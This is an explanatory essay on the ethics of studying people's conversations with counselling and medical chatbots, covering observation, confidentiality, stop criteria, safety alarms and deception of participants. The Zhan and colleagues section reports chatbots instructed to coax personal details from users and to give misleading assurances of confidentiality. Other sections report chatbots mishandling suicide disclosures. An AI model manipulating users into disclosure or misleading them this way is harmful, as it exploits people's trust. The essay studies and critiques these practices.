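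Anonymous data can also be hard to use. Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues tested Fido, a Polish chatbot on Facebook Messenger, in a trial with 81 young adults (*Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, 2024). They had planned to analyse each person's use of Fido, but for technical and ethical reasons they couldn't link the anonymous usage data to the questionnaires, so they could only analyse usage for the group as a whole. Their finding that loneliness fell among people who used Fido more often therefore relies on participants' own reports of how often they used it.

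Researchers can also collect real prompts without watching anyone's screen. In the seven-country survey for *From Chatbots to Confidants*, people could submit their most recent request for emotional support after removing names and other identifying details. The researchers collected 731 prompts this way, but they couldn't see what people had removed or which requests people had decided not to submit.

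### Does being watched change what people disclose?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, ran into this problem with ELIZA, the chatbot he built in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) reproduces his 1967 account of his secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences while he watched, and then asked him to leave the room.

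Weizenbaum retold the story in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) and added that he had suggested setting up the system so that he could examine everyone's conversations with it, perhaps overnight. People promptly accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts. He took this as clear evidence that they were talking to the computer as if it were a person. Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023) quotes part of this passage.

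In Weizenbaum's book, the protest is against a proposal, and he doesn't say who protested. In a later version, Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, some users refuse to let him record their conversations, and in other retellings the secretary objects to the logs.

These stories show that some people mind being watched or recorded, but not that they disclose less when they are. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that students and colleagues confided in ELIZA while Weizenbaum looked on. The secretary may have wanted to keep what she typed from her boss in particular.

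Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people answer health-screening questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a human did. People who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing and tried less to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The study only indirectly tests how a silent observer affects people, because the other participants believed the human was running the interview.

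Survey research has found a similar effect. Roger Tourangeau and Tom Smith (1996) randomly assigned people to answer sensitive questions either asked by an interviewer or by themselves on a computer. Those who answered by themselves reported more illicit drug use and more sexual partners.

Recording may itself change what participants say. In a small 1965 study, Roberts and Renzaglia compared counselling interviews recorded with visible equipment to interviews recorded secretly, a practice few ethics boards would approve today. Clients spoke more favourably about themselves when they knew they were being recorded.

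None of these experiments tested how people type to a modern chatbot while a researcher watches their shared screen. A direct test would be fairly easy and would need no deception. Researchers could randomly assign people to live screen sharing, screen recording only, or handing over the chat log afterwards, and compare how many personal details they typed. Until someone does this, it is safest to assume that people hold something back in observed sessions. If nobody mentions suicide in 17 such sessions, the same people might still mention it when typing alone.

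### Live reading and recording

Weizenbaum's secretary objected to a person in the room, and the protesters to someone reading their conversations later. An interviewer who reads a conversation live sees each sentence once, can respond to it and may misremember it. A recording lets people who were not on the call pause on a notification or search the transcript for a name, and a court can demand the file.

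Screen sharing also reveals drafts. If a participant types "I can't cope with the baby", deletes it and sends "I'm a bit tired", the interviewer sees both sentences. A screen recording also captures both, while the chat log normally contains only the one she sent. Many participants won't have thought of this, so the researcher should mention it before they start typing.

Consent to having a chat read live and consent to having it recorded don't cover each other. A participant may accept that a stranger will read her log next month but be unable to write freely while somebody follows every word. Researchers should ask about the two separately and say who may watch the recording later.

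Researchers should also tell participants both whether they can read messages and whether they plan to. Otherwise, some participants will feel watched when nobody is reading. In the Fido trial, the researchers could in principle read individual messages because Messenger formally treats a chatbot as a way of writing to a Facebook page, and they disclosed this in the consent form.

### Legal limits on confidentiality

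Researchers can't always keep a promise of confidentiality. In the early 2000s, interviewers for a Boston College project recorded former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep the tapes closed until the speakers died. In 2011 US prosecutors, acting for the British authorities, subpoenaed tapes that might bear on a 1972 murder. The college fought the subpoenas in court but had to hand over some of the interviews.

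Courts can also order a chatbot company to keep its copy of the chats. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI, which The New York Times was suing over copyright, to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted several months. A research team that had promised participants that their chats would be deleted within 30 days could have broken that promise without knowing it. It is safer to state the company's usual deletion period and add that a court may extend it.

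In the United States, a Certificate of Confidentiality offers stronger protection. It forbids researchers to disclose identifiable, sensitive information in legal proceedings unless the participant consents. The National Institutes of Health issues certificates automatically for research it funds that collects such information, and other researchers can apply for one. The protection covers copies, though lawyers could dispute whether that includes text in an AI company's logs. Another reason to use a study account is that the certificate probably protects a participant less when she uses her own, because the company then holds the chat as part of its ordinary service to her.

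A certificate doesn't override laws that require people to report certain dangers, such as child abuse. These duties vary by place and profession. In Texas, anyone with reason to believe that someone is abusing a child must report it. The duty to protect a person whom a patient has threatened comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision of the California Supreme Court, and generally applies to therapists. A graduate student running a chatbot session could therefore have to report child abuse but have no legal duty to warn the target of a threat. Researchers should tell participants which rules apply before they start typing, in plain words such as "If you write that someone is hurting a child, we have to report it."

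Often no law requires the team to make a report, for example when an adult writes about harming herself. A team with a certificate then generally needs her consent to share identifiable details outside the study, so it should ask for that consent before the session begins.

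## What must the observer do when a session becomes unsafe?

An observer who sees a participant write about suicide, or sees the chatbot give advice that could injure someone, has very little time to decide whether to step in. Research teams can make part of this decision beforehand by writing stop criteria, which are conditions under which the observer must interrupt the session.

### The AMIE study

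AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is an experimental Google chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. From April to November 2025, Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested it with people who had booked urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 adults completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before their doctor's appointments.

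A physician watched every chat live. Patients joined a video call and shared their screens, and the physician, whom the team called an AI supervisor, turned off camera and microphone once the chat began. Patients knew that the physician was still watching but could no longer see them. Seven board-certified specialists in internal medicine shared the work. The team trained them to interrupt a chat in any of four situations:

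1. They were immediately worried that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
2. The patient showed significant emotional distress related to the exchange with the AI.
3. Something in the conversation suggested that the patient could come to clinical harm.
4. The patient asked to end the session.

The second criterion is too narrow for counselling research. If a woman starts crying because a question has reminded her of her brother's death, the AI is arguably not the source of her distress, and a supervisor who read the criterion literally could let the chat continue. A counselling study should treat any significant distress as meeting the criterion, whatever its source.

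The team first ran a pilot with ten patients, then paused recruitment as planned while staff read all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision was working. The team then resumed without making any changes. The pause was sensible because someone reading a transcript afterwards may find a warning sign that the supervisor missed and so couldn't report.

As soon as a chat ended, the supervisor debriefed the patient on the same call, answering concerns and correcting any errors AMIE had made. The patient's own doctor also received the transcript before the appointment. This second check was less reliable, because in 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, they reported having had no chance to read the transcript or its summary.

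No supervisor stopped a chat, but on three occasions a supervisor made a remark to the patient during the chat or at the end. In the first, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and there was none. In the second, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. The first two come close to meeting the criterion about clinical harm, since a doctor only rules out an emergency if she thinks there might be one. Anyone who reports that no chats were stopped should also report these three remarks.

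Of the 114 people who began a session, 100 finished. Seven didn't finish because of protocol deviations or technical problems on their side, and five because the system failed. The other two were excluded during the chat when they were found to meet the study's exclusion criteria, one for a reason related to pregnancy and the other for one related to mental health. Both wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in the clinic's records. By the team's criteria, these exclusions were not safety stops, but a patient who has just started to describe a mental health problem may feel dismissed when she learns that she can't continue. An observer should handle such an exclusion as carefully as a safety stop and make sure that the patient has somewhere else to take the problem.

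### What zero stops can prove

Suppose that every session has the same probability *p* of needing a stop, and that one session doesn't affect another. The probability of getting through *n* sessions without a stop is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the one-sided 95% upper bound, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no stops:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

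For the 100 AMIE chats, the upper bound on the true rate of stopped sessions is about 3%. A trained interviewer supervised 30 sessions with Thought-GPS, a chatbot for re-examining distressing thoughts, and stopped none, which gives a bound of about 9.5%. A team would need 299 sessions without a stop to lower the bound to 1%, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%.

Small studies usually miss rare events, even serious ones. If one session in 1,000 led to a crisis, a study of 100 sessions would have about a 90% chance of including none.

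The calculation also assumes that supervisors recognise every session that meets a criterion. If they noticed only half, the bound for AMIE would double to about 6%. The supervisors' own decisions determined the number of stops, which was one of the study's main outcomes. Some supervisors also sat on the panel that rated the quality of the chats, and all the panel's members were co-authors of the paper. Brodeur and colleagues made sure that nobody rated a chat they had supervised, which protects the ratings but not the count of stops. A physician with no stake in the result could apply the four criteria to the transcripts and see whether she would have stopped any chats.

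Even a perfect count would apply only to similar sessions. Patients whom clinic staff had identified as needing emergency care were not eligible. The team also changed AMIE's underlying model after the first 50 chats, so the 3% figure combines results from two systems. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that patients, knowing a physician was watching, were probably less likely to confront AMIE with claims they had found online, as people can freely do at home. Such claims can make a language model's replies less safe.

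### Live supervision, automatic alarms and later review

In the Thought-GPS study, Xu and colleagues had both an automatic safeguard and an interviewer. If a participant expressed general distress, the chatbot gave a brief, supportive response and continued the exercise. If the language model classified the risk as acute, a fixed rule paused the exercise and directed the participant to emergency services and other human help. The researchers relied on the interviewer as the study's safeguard because nobody had validated the automatic system as a way of assessing risk. The interviewer could also step in if a participant tried to use the tool for something outside its purpose.

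In the 30 sessions, neither the interviewer nor the software found a participant at acute risk. This is mild evidence that the software doesn't raise constant false alarms. Because no crisis occurred, the sessions can't show whether the software would detect one.

Live supervision becomes impractical when people use a chatbot for weeks. In Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders either got access to a chatbot called Therabot or joined a waiting list. The waiting list had 104 people, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, so 106 had the chatbot. They used it for an average of about six hours over four weeks. To supervise all of it live, staff would have had to watch more than 600 hours of conversation that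 could start at any time of day or night.

Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* explains how the Therabot team combined an automatic alarm with human review. A separate model checked the messages for signs of crisis. When it found any, a flashing button offered a direct connection to emergency services or a crisis line, and a member of the care team called or texted the participant. Clinicians and researchers also reviewed Therabot's replies and contacted participants to correct any that were inappropriate.

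In the Therabot trial, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct replies, such as those giving medical advice. These figures can't be compared directly with AMIE's zero stops, because Therabot's participants had mental health problems and used it for much longer. The trial had excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, but safety concerns still arose. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no medication or other therapy at the time, according to Dartmouth, so for many of them the study team may have been the only professionals who could notice a problem.

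Researchers can often wait until a later review to correct poor advice about sleep or exercise. For emergencies, a study also needs an alarm that reaches a person on duty.

Alarms can go off when there is no crisis and can miss a real one. Nicholas Jacobson, who led Therabot's development, told Hepburn that the model sometimes flagged people who were talking about death but did not intend to act on their thoughts. These false alarms take up staff time and may annoy participants, but they are easier to count than missed crises because staff find out about them.

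In *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 users of Ash, a commercial mental health chatbot. They reported that automatic checks had flagged 76 sessions, or 1.02%. A clinician reviewed each one and confirmed that the user had received details of crisis lines or emergency services. The researchers concluded that the safeguards had worked as designed, but the 76 sessions support this only for risks that the software detected. The 1.02% figure implies roughly 7,400 other sessions, and the researchers report no comparable clinical review of those. Even if clinicians read 299 of them at random and found nothing worrying, the upper bound on the rate of missed cases would be 1%, or about 74 sessions.

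Hull and colleagues also tested Ash before looking at the users' results. They generated 1,000 replies to ten prompts about subjects such as delusions and suicidal thoughts, and 87.7% of the replies passed an automatic assessment. The safeguards then blocked all the replies that failed. This test is better evidence than the count of flags, because the researchers knew which replies should trigger the safeguards. But ten prompts cover few of the ways people talk about suicide.

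| Study | Who or what watches | What happens when risk appears | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | A physician, live | The physician interrupts the chat | No stops and three remarks in 100 chats |
| Thought-GPS | A trained interviewer, live, and an automatic check | The interviewer can pause or end the session; the software pauses the exercise | No stops in 30 sessions |
| Therabot | An automatic check and staff who review replies | The chat continues while staff call or text | 15 safety interventions and 13 corrections |
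| Ash | An automatic check, with clinicians reviewing flagged sessions | The software blocks and replaces unsafe replies | 76 flagged sessions |

### When to interrupt

Developers disagree about whether a chatbot should keep talking to someone in crisis. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes a coaching chatbot that clients use between therapy appointments. If the software detects a serious safety concern, it pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and alerts the therapist, who decides when to restore access. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) describes a depression-screening chatbot that ended the session when its safety check was triggered, sent a scripted message of support and referred the user to services in their country. Therabot never ended the conversation, even if the participant ignored the button and the care team's calls. Jacobson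 reasoned that shutting down something a person is willing to use could itself lead to serious harm.

His argument is strong for someone alone at home, but much weaker in an observed session, because the observer can stop the chatbot and continue the conversation herself, so the participant still has someone to talk to. If a participant writes that she wants to die, the observer might say: "I've paused the chat because of what you just wrote. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" A 2014 review by Dazzi and co-authors found no evidence that asking about suicide increases suicidal thoughts, and some evidence that it may reduce them, although some researchers worry that such a direct question could plant the idea.

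The observer should then stay on the call until the clinician on duty has joined. She should also ask for the participant's phone number and current location at the start of the session, because participants aren't always where the research team expects. The clinic had to cancel one AMIE patient's video appointment because the patient was outside Massachusetts. In an emergency, an observer who assumed that patient was at home could have sent an ambulance to the wrong place.

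Less urgent problems need smaller interventions. AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation could have waited until the debriefing. But if the chatbot tells a participant to stop taking lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, the observer should correct the advice immediately. Although the participant is unlikely to act on it during the call, they could leave or lose their connection before the debriefing. A brief correction is enough, and the chat can usually continue once the participant has understood it.

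Once the observer speaks, the participant's messages are partly a response to her, and the session no longer shows what the chatbot would have achieved alone. The team should log the time and wording of each remark, and analyse the conversation before and after it separately. Losing part of a session matters much less than the participant's safety. It is harder to resist waiting for one more reply, because researchers can rarely get evidence of how a chatbot responds to a real disclosure. They can get most of that evidence without making the participant wait if she lets them remove identifying details from her message, send it to the chatbot later and read the reply themselves.

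### Who is qualified to watch

Who should observe depends on what could go wrong. AMIE's patients had physical complaints, so the supervisors needed to recognise dangerous medical advice and symptoms of an emergency. Internal medicine specialists can do this, but an interviewer without medical training might not be able to. In a counselling study, the observer must recognise suicidal thoughts, including vague ones, and be able to talk about them calmly.

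The Zenny and Thought-GPS teams included a clinical psychologist and relied on trained or experienced interviewers. This is reasonable for fairly stable participants if the interviewer can reach a clinician within a few minutes. If a study recruits people with recent suicidal thoughts, someone experienced in assessing suicide risk should be watching.

*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) compares AMIE's supervision with the way doctors oversee trainees who see patients. The comparison is helpful but flatters the chatbot, because a good trainee asks for help when unsure, while AMIE's supervisors had to spot problems for themselves.

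The supervising physicians also had to act as technical support, because many patients needed help with logging in, microphone settings and screen sharing. A second member of staff could take over these tasks so that the physician could concentrate on the patient. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to take part, and participants tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients. People over 60 made more than half of those other patients' visits. Live supervision made the study safer, but the equipment it required probably kept out some of the older patients who might have found the chatbot most difficult.

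### Professionals who play the client

The AMIE team excluded mental health complaints because nobody had validated the system for psychiatric problems, even in simulations. None of the patients needed to go to an emergency department, so the study couldn't show whether AMIE would send patients there when necessary. Yoo and colleagues also left crisis scenarios out of the Zenny sessions. Because of such exclusions, supervised studies provide the least evidence about the people most likely to need an observer to interrupt, even though those people can use commercial chatbots unsupervised.

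Clinicians and trained peers can stand in for these people by playing clients. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a Brown University study, used two versions of this method. Over 18 months, seven peer counsellors trained in cognitive behavioural therapy held 110 "self-counselling" sessions with various language models and met weekly to discuss what went wrong. The researchers also took 27 public transcripts of sessions between people and human counsellors, had a language model write the counsellor's replies, and asked three licensed psychologists to assess them. The researchers identified 15 ethical risks, including poor handling of suicidal feelings.

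The researchers simulated sessions in the second part to avoid harming real participants. However, the client's messages in the transcripts were responses to a human counsellor, so the psychologists couldn't see how a client would have reacted to the model. A bad reply might have made a real person stop talking or become more upset. The self-counselling sessions didn't have this problem, but if the peer counsellors discussed their own troubles in them, they took on some of the risk that the simulations were meant to avoid.

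In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) used a tighter script. Forty-three therapists and trainees played five fictional clients, who revealed seven risk factors for suicide one at a time, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt. Participants put each statement into their own words and rated the reply from OLMo-2-32b, an open-source language model, before sending the next. Across 829 replies, the model nearly always expressed empathy, but it invited the client to keep talking about the problem only 14% of the time. By the seventh turn, it was only 16% as likely to offer such an invitation as on the first.

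This finding is useful to anyone deciding what a chatbot should do in a crisis, because a reply can contain sympathy and a helpline number and still close the conversation. It would have been very hard to obtain ethically from 43 suicidal people. But the fictional clients disclosed the next risk factor whatever the model replied, and only the person who wrote each message rated the reply to it. As Judd and colleagues acknowledge, the results can't show how the replies would affect a person at risk.

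In Moylan and Doherty (2025), *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, eight professionals had more freedom. They talked to two commercial chatbots, Wysa and Replika, as their own clients might, and then discussed screenshots of the conversations in interviews. Both chatbots were slow to recognise language about suicide. When a social worker playing a victim of domestic abuse disclosed the abuse to Wysa, the chatbot suggested a grounding exercise. The conversations took place in 2023, so they are weak evidence about current versions, and the participants had on average less than two years' professional experience. One clear failure is still enough to show that a chatbot can fail in that way, but eight participants are too few to show how often it happens.

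Playing a client can be distressing too. One crisis line volunteer in the study played someone who had been raped as a child. Moylan and Doherty gave participants a list of support services and invited them to get in touch if they wanted to talk about their participation. Researchers should also let people refuse or swap a scenario without giving a reason, since therapists may have been through the same things as their clients.

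Professionals may also portray users unrealistically. They know what a good reply looks like and can steer a conversation back on course. Iftikhar and colleagues found that users with less clinical knowledge were more exposed to inappropriate replies. Real patients rated AMIE's conversations lower than actors had in earlier studies, although the system had changed in between. Computer-generated conversations have a similar weakness. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a comparison in which real and synthetic therapy dialogues were almost equally easy to read but differed considerably in how the therapist monitored the client's distress.

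Role-play is therefore best at finding failures before a vulnerable person encounters them. If a chatbot mishandles a therapist's imitation of a suicidal client, the team has no reason to try it on a real one. If it does well, the next step could be a few sessions with people who have had suicidal thoughts but are now stable, with an experienced clinician watching each session. The team could then pause and read every transcript, as the AMIE researchers did after their first ten patients, before inviting anyone at greater risk.

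## May participants be misled about whether a human or a machine is replying?

Label experiments can show how much people's opinion of AI affects their view of a counselling session, but they can involve telling people with real worries that an AI's replies come from a human. Wizard of Oz studies depend on telling participants that a human's replies come from a machine. Researchers who use incomplete disclosure say nothing false but may withhold the study's purpose.

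A participant who thinks a human is replying may believe that a person cares about her when she is talking to a machine. If she mistakes a human for a machine, she may type things she would never show a stranger. A participant who doesn't know the purpose of a study can't decide whether she wants to help with it.

### A human presented as an AI

Bell, Wood and Sarkar (2019), in *Perceptions of Chatbots in Therapy*, recruited ten people in Cambridge who reported symptoms of stress but had never had a mental health diagnosis or treatment. Each had two 30-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by text. Five knew they were chatting with a therapist. The other five believed they were using a chatbot, but a psychotherapist and a researcher together chose its replies from a prepared script, which had gaps for the participant's own words. In interviews afterwards, all five people in the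 chatbot group said without prompting that they had been talking to a chatbot.

Participants rated the supposed chatbot's sessions as less smooth than the therapist's (5.0 against 6.1 on a seven-point scale) and less enjoyable. The evidence for the difference in smoothness is weaker than the reported *p*-value of 0.011 suggests, because each person's two sessions seem to have been counted as if they came from two people. With five people in each group, the same averages and spreads would give a *p*-value of about 0.07. The replies differed as well as the label, since the therapist could write freely and the chatbot's operators had to follow a script. The script was probably why one participant complained of "repetition of what I said".

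Having a psychotherapist operate the chatbot made the sessions safer, because she could notice signs of danger. But participants thought software was picking up their keywords, when in fact two people were reading every message. Gale Lucas and colleagues found in 2014 that people are less afraid of disclosing things when they believe no human is involved, so this deception may draw out information that participants would have kept from a person. Researchers can largely avoid the problem by writing on the consent form that staff may read messages as they arrive, which is true and doesn't reveal who writes the replies. Bell and colleagues had ethics approval and written consent, but their paper describes no debriefing, so it is unclear whether the five participants ever learned who had been replying.

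The team had a human secretly reply as the chatbot because no sufficiently advanced therapy chatbot existed in 2019. That reason mostly no longer applies. A team asking the same question today could use a real chatbot, tell everyone the truth, and get results about something people actually use.

### Incomplete disclosure

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, studied whether chatbots could get people to reveal personal details. They randomly assigned 502 people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, to one of 12 chatbots, nine of which had instructions to ask for such details. The consent form and information sheet described the study only as research on people's experience of using a chatbot. This was true but incomplete, since participants did rate the experience. At the end, the researchers explained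 the full purpose and why they had withheld it, and let participants withdraw their data without penalty.

The researchers had a good reason to withhold the purpose. Someone who knows that a chatbot is designed to elicit personal details will guard them, so the study would have measured how people behave once warned. The researchers also limited the possible harm by running the chatbots on their university's own computers, so no outside company received the conversations. Participants had agreed to let the team publish anonymised chats, but it decided not to because it couldn't reliably remove identifying details.

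Zhan and colleagues call incomplete disclosure a "very mild form of deception", but it was less mild than usual in their study because many people would have wanted to know about the chatbots' instructions before deciding to take part. Some of the chatbots also had instructions to offer sympathy and assure users of confidentiality. A user could easily take this assurance to mean that nobody would read the chat, although the researchers were saving it for analysis. A chatbot can therefore mislead participants even if the consent form contains nothing false. An ethics board reviewing such a study should ask to see the chatbot's instructions as well as the form.

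The researchers could also have added a sentence to the form such as "We will explain the full purpose at the end." This would have told participants that the form left something out without revealing what.

### An AI presented as a human

Keung and So (2025), in *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, tested whether people in Hong Kong would think less of a counselling session if they believed an AI was conducting it. They recruited 161 adults and analysed the answers of 110. All were native Cantonese speakers who reported no psychiatric diagnosis and no experience of online counselling. Each participant named a problem and discussed it by text for 50 minutes. The same chatbot, based on GPT-4, wrote all the replies, but the researcher told each participant to expect either a human or an AI, depending on a coin flip.

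The researchers had to say several other false things to make the human counsellor believable. They told recruits that the study was about attitudes to both human and AI counselling, and that they might receive support from a human counsellor, although nobody could. The opening questionnaires were mostly about AI, which might have seemed odd to people expecting a human, so the researchers told them that the questions would show whether earlier experience of AI affected attitudes to human counselling. They also included questions about human counselling that they never analysed, to make participants less suspicious.

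The chatbot also had to reply slowly. Keung and So timed its replies to match someone who reads 259 Chinese characters a minute and types 57. If a participant sent 50 characters and the chatbot answered with 80, the participant would wait about 96 seconds, 12 for reading and 84 for typing. During the wait, the screen showed a typing signal and the participant couldn't write anything.

Another cover story explained interruptions. If a participant left the chat page idle, the session could restart, and the chatbot would presumably greet her as a stranger. The researcher told participants who expected a human that a restart might mean a new counsellor on duty had taken over.

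Participants had up to 12 hours after the chat to rate it. Those who had expected a human then learned that they had chatted with an AI, and rated the session again. At the end, both groups received an online form explaining the study's real aims.

| Average rating out of 10 | Expected a human, before learning the truth | The same people, after learning the truth | Expected an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
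| Felt heard, understood and respected | 7.53 | 7.00 | 6.55 |
| Counsellor worked on the chosen problem | 7.64 | 6.89 | 6.58 |
| Approach was a good fit | 6.93 | 6.64 | 6.24 |
| Overall satisfaction | 7.22 | 6.76 | 6.45 |
| Deserved another session | 6.29 | 5.76 | 5.89 |
| All five questions | 7.12 | 6.61 | 6.34 |

### How much the label mattered

The two groups differed by 0.78 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 1.34. Keung and So report this result with a "Hedges' correction of 1.55", which a reader could mistake for an enormous effect. The figure is almost certainly the standardiser, the number by which statisticians divide a difference to express it in standard deviations. SPSS, the program the researchers used, prints the standardiser beside the effect size. The standard deviations in the two groups were 1.53 and 1.56, so the effect size is:

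*d* = (7.12 − 6.34) / 1.55 ≈ 0.5

This is conventionally a medium effect. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random participant who expected a human would give a higher rating than a random participant who expected an AI about 64% of the time, compared with 86% for an effect of 1.55. The same mistake appears in the comparison of the groups before the chat, where a difference of 0.01 points in anxiety about learning to use AI is listed with an effect size of 0.90. An ethics board that accepted the 1.55 figure would think the label mattered three times as much as it did, and might therefore allow more deception in a follow-up study.

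The typing delays may explain part of the difference. Both groups had the same settings, so people who expected an AI also waited through the simulated typing. A wait of a minute and a half is normal from a person but seems like a fault in a chatbot. If annoyance with the slow replies partly caused the lower ratings, a test at normal chatbot speeds might find a smaller effect.

The researchers excluded 51 people, including 27 who chatted for less than 40 minutes and 20 who left the study. If dissatisfied people were more likely to stop early, and did so more often in one group, excluding them would bias the comparison. Keung and So can't check this because they kept only the valid responses.

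The researchers attribute the lower ratings to "perceptual fear", meaning that people judge an AI to be worse than it is. But none of the four kinds of anxiety about AI that they measured was significantly related to the ratings. The study suggests that the label changes how people rate a session, but offers little evidence that fear is the reason.

The fall to 6.61 is even harder to interpret. Ratings dropped most on whether the counsellor had worked on the participant's chosen problem, although the truth about the counsellor couldn't change what they had discussed. Participants may have thought less of the conversation in hindsight, or they may have been annoyed at the researchers for lying. Only the people who had been misled rated the session twice, so the study can't separate these explanations.

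### What the rules require

*Honesty in Human Subject Research* (Um, 2024) sets out the conditions for deception in standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code. The study's value must justify the deception, and there must be no feasible, equally effective method without it. Researchers may not deceive people about a study that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

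The US Common Rule exempts some studies from most of its requirements. One exemption, in section 46.104(d)(3) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects*, covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. The definition reproduced in Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* requires these to be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and not likely to do significant lasting harm. The researcher must also have no reason to think that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. Examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles in a noisy room. A study that deceives participants about its nature or purposes qualifies only if they agree beforehand to being unaware of these or misled about them.

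The exemption for benign behavioral interventions exists because a full review would add little. SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from a committee that advises the US health department, give two reasons: the risk of harm is low, and asking for agreement in advance respects people's autonomy. The second reason doesn't apply when researchers lie to participants without warning, even if the study is harmless.

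Researchers who don't qualify can ask an ethics board to waive or alter the consent requirements under section 46.116(f). The board must find that the study poses no more than minimal risk, that the researchers couldn't practicably carry it out without the change, and that the change won't adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. If the study uses identifiable information, the researchers must also show that they couldn't practicably do without the identifiers. Whenever appropriate, they must give participants the missing information afterwards.

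A board can't relax the reasonable-person test when it alters consent, so an altered form can't mislead participants about whether the counsellor is human. Under a literal reading of the rules, the board would have to waive consent altogether to allow this deception, even though every participant signs a form.

Neither set of rules automatically applies to a study in Hong Kong, but checking the study against them shows which parts of its design the researchers would need to justify.

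| Test | How Keung and So's study does |
|---|---|
| APA: significant value | Arguable. The result helps people interpret ratings of AI counsellors |
| APA: no effective alternative without deception | Doubtful for attitudes in general, stronger for people's views of their own sessions |
| APA: no severe distress expected | Probably passes, since people with a diagnosis could not join |
| APA: early explanation and data withdrawal | Passes on timing. The paper describes no offer to withdraw data |
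| 46.104(d)(3): benign intervention | Fails. Participants did not agree to be misled, and personal problems can be embarrassing |
| 46.116(f): minimal risk | Plausible, but depends on the problem each person brings |
| 46.116(f): impracticable without the change | Same doubts as for the APA's test of alternatives |
| 46.116(f): rights and welfare | Doubtful, because of the false prospect of a human counsellor |
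| 46.116(f): information afterwards | Passes |

If the study failed the test for the exemption in the United States, it would have to go to an ethics board, but it wouldn't be forbidden. That seems right for a 50-minute conversation about a personal problem.

The study may not pass the distress test, even though it appears to. People without a diagnosis may still be unwell, particularly where it is hard to see a psychiatrist. Participants rated the stress of their chosen problem at 6.44 out of 10 on average, so some probably had serious problems. Bell and colleagues screened their ten volunteers with a depression questionnaire, and a study that misleads people about who or what is counselling them should screen participants at least as carefully.

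### Scientific value and the right to decide

The Hong Kong experiment addressed a worthwhile question. Health services will compare AI counsellors with human ones partly by asking clients how satisfied they are. If the word "AI" lowers ratings by itself, a service could reject a chatbot that helps people as much as its staff do. Keung and So note that some areas of Hong Kong have waits of more than 100 weeks for psychiatric services, so wrongly rejecting a useful chatbot could leave people without help while they wait.

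The finding doesn't justify hiding AI from clients. Keung and So call that "unacceptable" because clients have a right to know what kind of support they are getting and with whom they are sharing their problems. Study participants would seem to have the same right. Misleading them may be easier to defend, since a research session is short and they are told the truth at the end, while a client might never find out. But participants would have to know that they were giving up the right, and these participants didn't.

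Um argues that people have a right not to be deceived, and that researchers can violate it even when their lie changes no decision and upsets nobody. For example, it would be wrong to lie to a woman about her bank balance even if she had no plans to spend the money. Extra payment or an apology can't give the participant back her choice, and a researcher who plans the apology along with the lie can hardly be sincere. Um accepts that more important considerations can override the right, such as saving an innocent person's life or making an urgent medical discovery, but a study of satisfaction ratings is far less important than either.

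In 2004, David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed a less strict test that would allow some deception, but not about anything that would affect people's willingness to participate, including the risks and potential benefits. Um objects that this leaves researchers guessing what participants would mind. Most people might not mind a certain lie, but a particular participant might, and the purpose of seeking consent is to ask her. Um doesn't expect researchers to foresee every preference. If a participant hates pink and nobody thought to mention that the laboratory walls were pink, nobody has been dishonest. That differs from deliberately misleading her on the assumption that she won't care.

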